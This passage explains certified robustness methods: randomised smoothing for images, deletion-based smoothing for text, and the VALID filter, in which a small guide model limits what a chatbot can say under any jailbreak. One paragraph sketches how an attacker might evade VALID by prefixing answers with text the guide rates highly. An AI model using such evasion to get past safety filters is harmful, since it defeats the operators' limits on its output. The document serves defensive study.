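Methods that use diffusion models still lead. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports beating every competitor on ImageNet except these, with a method that is 9 to 12 times faster. Diffusion methods can be very slow. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per picture for one version of DensePure and 6 seconds for a smaller version of their own network. When they gave DensePure a classifier of similar size to that network, it certified 38.4% of pictures at a radius of 1.0, compared with 45.2% for their network. Much of DensePure's lead in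 the table may therefore come from its larger classifier.

Noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Without smoothing, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of them. With smoothing, accuracy falls to 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% in the versions with the best results at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, respectively. A developer can't avoid this loss by choosing weak noise, because weak noise limits the radius that can be certified. With σ at 0.25, a radius of 1.0 can't be certified even if the classifier gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies.

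*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each picture. An attacker could try to change that choice, so the method makes it with a second smoothed classifier, certifies that classifier too, and divides the permitted error between the two votes. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the paper's own comparison, a fixed noise level (σ) of 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5 but certified nothing at 2.0. Choosing the noise level for each picture is therefore useful mainly to a developer who wants one system to cover both small and large changes.

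Limiting a network's weights can also give a guarantee, without sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. One run then gives a radius that holds with certainty, not just with some probability. They left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and instead mixed information across the picture by shifting parts of it sideways. At a radius of 1.0, this improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

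### Small changes to many pixels

The certified radii are small for pictures with many pixels. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values in total. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels. Brightening the whole picture by one such step is a change of length about 1.5, which is outside the first two radii in the table of results. A radius of 1.0 covers larger changes to individual values if they are concentrated, such as changing one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

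To cover every change of up to eight steps per value, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, the radius would have to be 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 copies the same label, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times that range.

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and averaging them reduces the noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 16, averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter, so the noise level σ and the certified radius can be four times as large. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a change four times as large in Euclidean distance, because there are 16 times as many pixels. Higher resolution therefore helps against changes to a fixed number of pixels but not against changes to the whole image.

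The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that seem natural to a person but are large by this measure, such as turning the picture slightly or moving it sideways. It ensures that the answer will stay the same, but not that the answer is right. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so Gaussian noise doesn't work on text. *RS-Del* (2023) uses random deletion instead, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applies it to text classifiers with any number of classes. The software makes many copies of a text, deletes each token in each copy with a fixed probability d, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a vote.

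Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability d^r, the software deletes all of them, and the rest of the text is just what it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning share by at most 1 − d^r, and the answer can't change if

p − (1 − d^r) > 1/2

Inserting or removing a token has less effect than replacing one, so the same r applies to any mix of these edits. The number of edits is called the edit distance.

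If all 100,000 copies get the same label and the permitted error is 0.001, a deletion rate of 50% certifies no edits, 90% certifies six, and 99% certifies 68. But a 200-token text keeps only about 20 tokens at 90%, and about two at 99%. A rate that suits a long article would leave almost nothing of a short message, so *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate vary from text to text.

A certificate for six edits covers every set of six edits, including edits that reverse the text's meaning. If a system labels "I would recommend this film" as praise and certifies one edit, it must give the same label after someone inserts "not". The method therefore suits tasks in which a few words should not change the label, such as deciding whether a long article is about politics or sport. It can also protect a filter for harmful requests against a short string of added characters, but not against an attacker who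 rewrites the request.

Chatbots pose a further obstacle because their free-form answers are rarely identical, so there is usually no majority to count. A developer could use another program to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless, but the certificate would then cover only the winning class. The number of runs needed is also prohibitive for large models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis requires 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input.

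### A second model that limits the first

Domain certification limits what a chatbot can write, whatever the prompt. A health service might want its chatbot to answer only medical questions, although the underlying model could also explain how to commit tax fraud. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) train a second, much smaller language model, the guide, from scratch on permitted topics only. Their method, VALID, uses the guide to filter the chatbot's answers before they reach the user.

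Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and let G(y) be the guide's probability of the same text. The guide never sees the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to influence it directly. The software draws an answer of N tokens from the main model and accepts it if

log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where the developer chooses k. In other words, the main model may give the answer at most 2^k times as much probability per token, on average, as the guide does. If the answer fails, the software draws another, up to T times, and then refuses.

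An accepted answer must have had a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each draw. With T draws, the altered system therefore satisfies

P(answer y to any prompt) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the limit holds for every jailbreak, including those not yet invented. The limit also requires no sampling or confidence level, because both models' probabilities can be calculated directly.

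For example, if the answers have ten tokens, k is 2 and the software draws once, the main model may exceed the guide by a factor of four per token.

| Answer | Main model, per token | Guide, per token | Ratio | Decision | Limit for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 10% | 5% | 2 | Accept | 1 in 10 million |
| Off topic | 10% | 1% | 10 | Reject | 1 in 95 trillion |

The off-topic answer has a limit above zero because another prompt could make it less probable under the main model, and the software would then accept it. Telling the model to repeat the forbidden text makes that text more probable, so the software rejects it. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes the answer improbable enough to pass.

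### The cost in refused answers

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, the main model was Llama-3-8B. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions with answers. The off-topic examples were general-knowledge questions and answers.

When the researchers set k so that the software rejected 10% of permitted answers, at least 95% of the off-topic answers in each of the three tests had a limit below one in 10 billion. In the medical test, the median limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability that the main model gave the same answer under an ordinary prompt.

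A domain certificate is stricter, because it requires the probability of every forbidden answer to be below one limit. Short answers are the hardest to exclude, since a few common words can be fairly probable even under a medical guide. In the medical test, bringing the probability of every off-topic example below one in 100,000 meant rejecting 15% of permitted answers.

The researchers also tested the system on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. A question counted only if the main model got it right and the filter accepted the correct written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000, and 47.7% with a limit of one in 10 billion, which lost about a third of the correct answers.

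Allowing more draws reduces how often the system refuses permitted prompts. If every permitted prompt had a 15% chance of rejection on each draw, three draws would reduce refusals to 0.3% and only triple the limit. Real prompts have different rejection rates, and some would be rejected every time, but Emde and colleagues found that more draws greatly increased acceptance while only slightly weakening the certificate.

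### One answer at a time

The limit applies to each off-topic text separately, not to the total chance of getting off-topic text. In the example, suppose that 25 tokens would work equally well at each of the ten positions and that the guide gives each token a probability of 1%. There are then about 95 trillion ways to word the forbidden answer, each with a limit of one in 95 trillion. These limits add up to 1, so the chatbot could give some version of the answer every time without violating the certificate.

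Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. They suggest limiting the probability of any one off-topic answer to about one in a billion. Over the year's 315 million requests, this limit keeps the expected number of times that answer appears below 0.32. It doesn't guarantee the same for the combined total of the thousands of ways in which a model could explain tax fraud.

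No one can list all the forbidden texts either, so the researchers establish the domain certificate only on a finite dataset of off-topic examples. Attackers can look for answers outside it. They might get the main model to begin its answer with a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability, which would raise the limit for the whole text. Emde and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities and the guide has never learned to write the harmful part.

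The guide also makes mistakes because it isn't given the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file tax returns, so a tax chatbot's guide may accept it as an answer to how often one should shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would help. The guide is too weak to tell a correct medical statement from a similar one that means the opposite, so the filter can keep a chatbot on the topic of medicine but doesn't make its medical advice safe.

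### Guarantees that belong to the altered system

Both guarantees apply only to the altered systems. A company that certifies the majority vote but runs the original image classifier once per picture, to save time, has no certificate for what it runs. The chatbot's guarantee is also lost if users can reach the main model without the filter.

After any change to an image classifier, the developer has to take the votes again. But VALID's limit depends only on the guide's probabilities, the length of the answer and the two settings, so it still holds after any change to the main model, provided the filter uses the new model's probabilities. This is a considerable advantage for a company that updates its model every few weeks, although an update may change how many permitted answers the filter rejects.

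Randomised smoothing covers every small change to one picture, while VALID covers every prompt but only one answer. Neither gives a failure rate in use, which still has to be measured with ordinary tests on representative inputs. Cohen and colleagues measured their 49% figure on 500 pictures, so the exact 95% confidence interval for similar pictures runs from about 45% to 53%.
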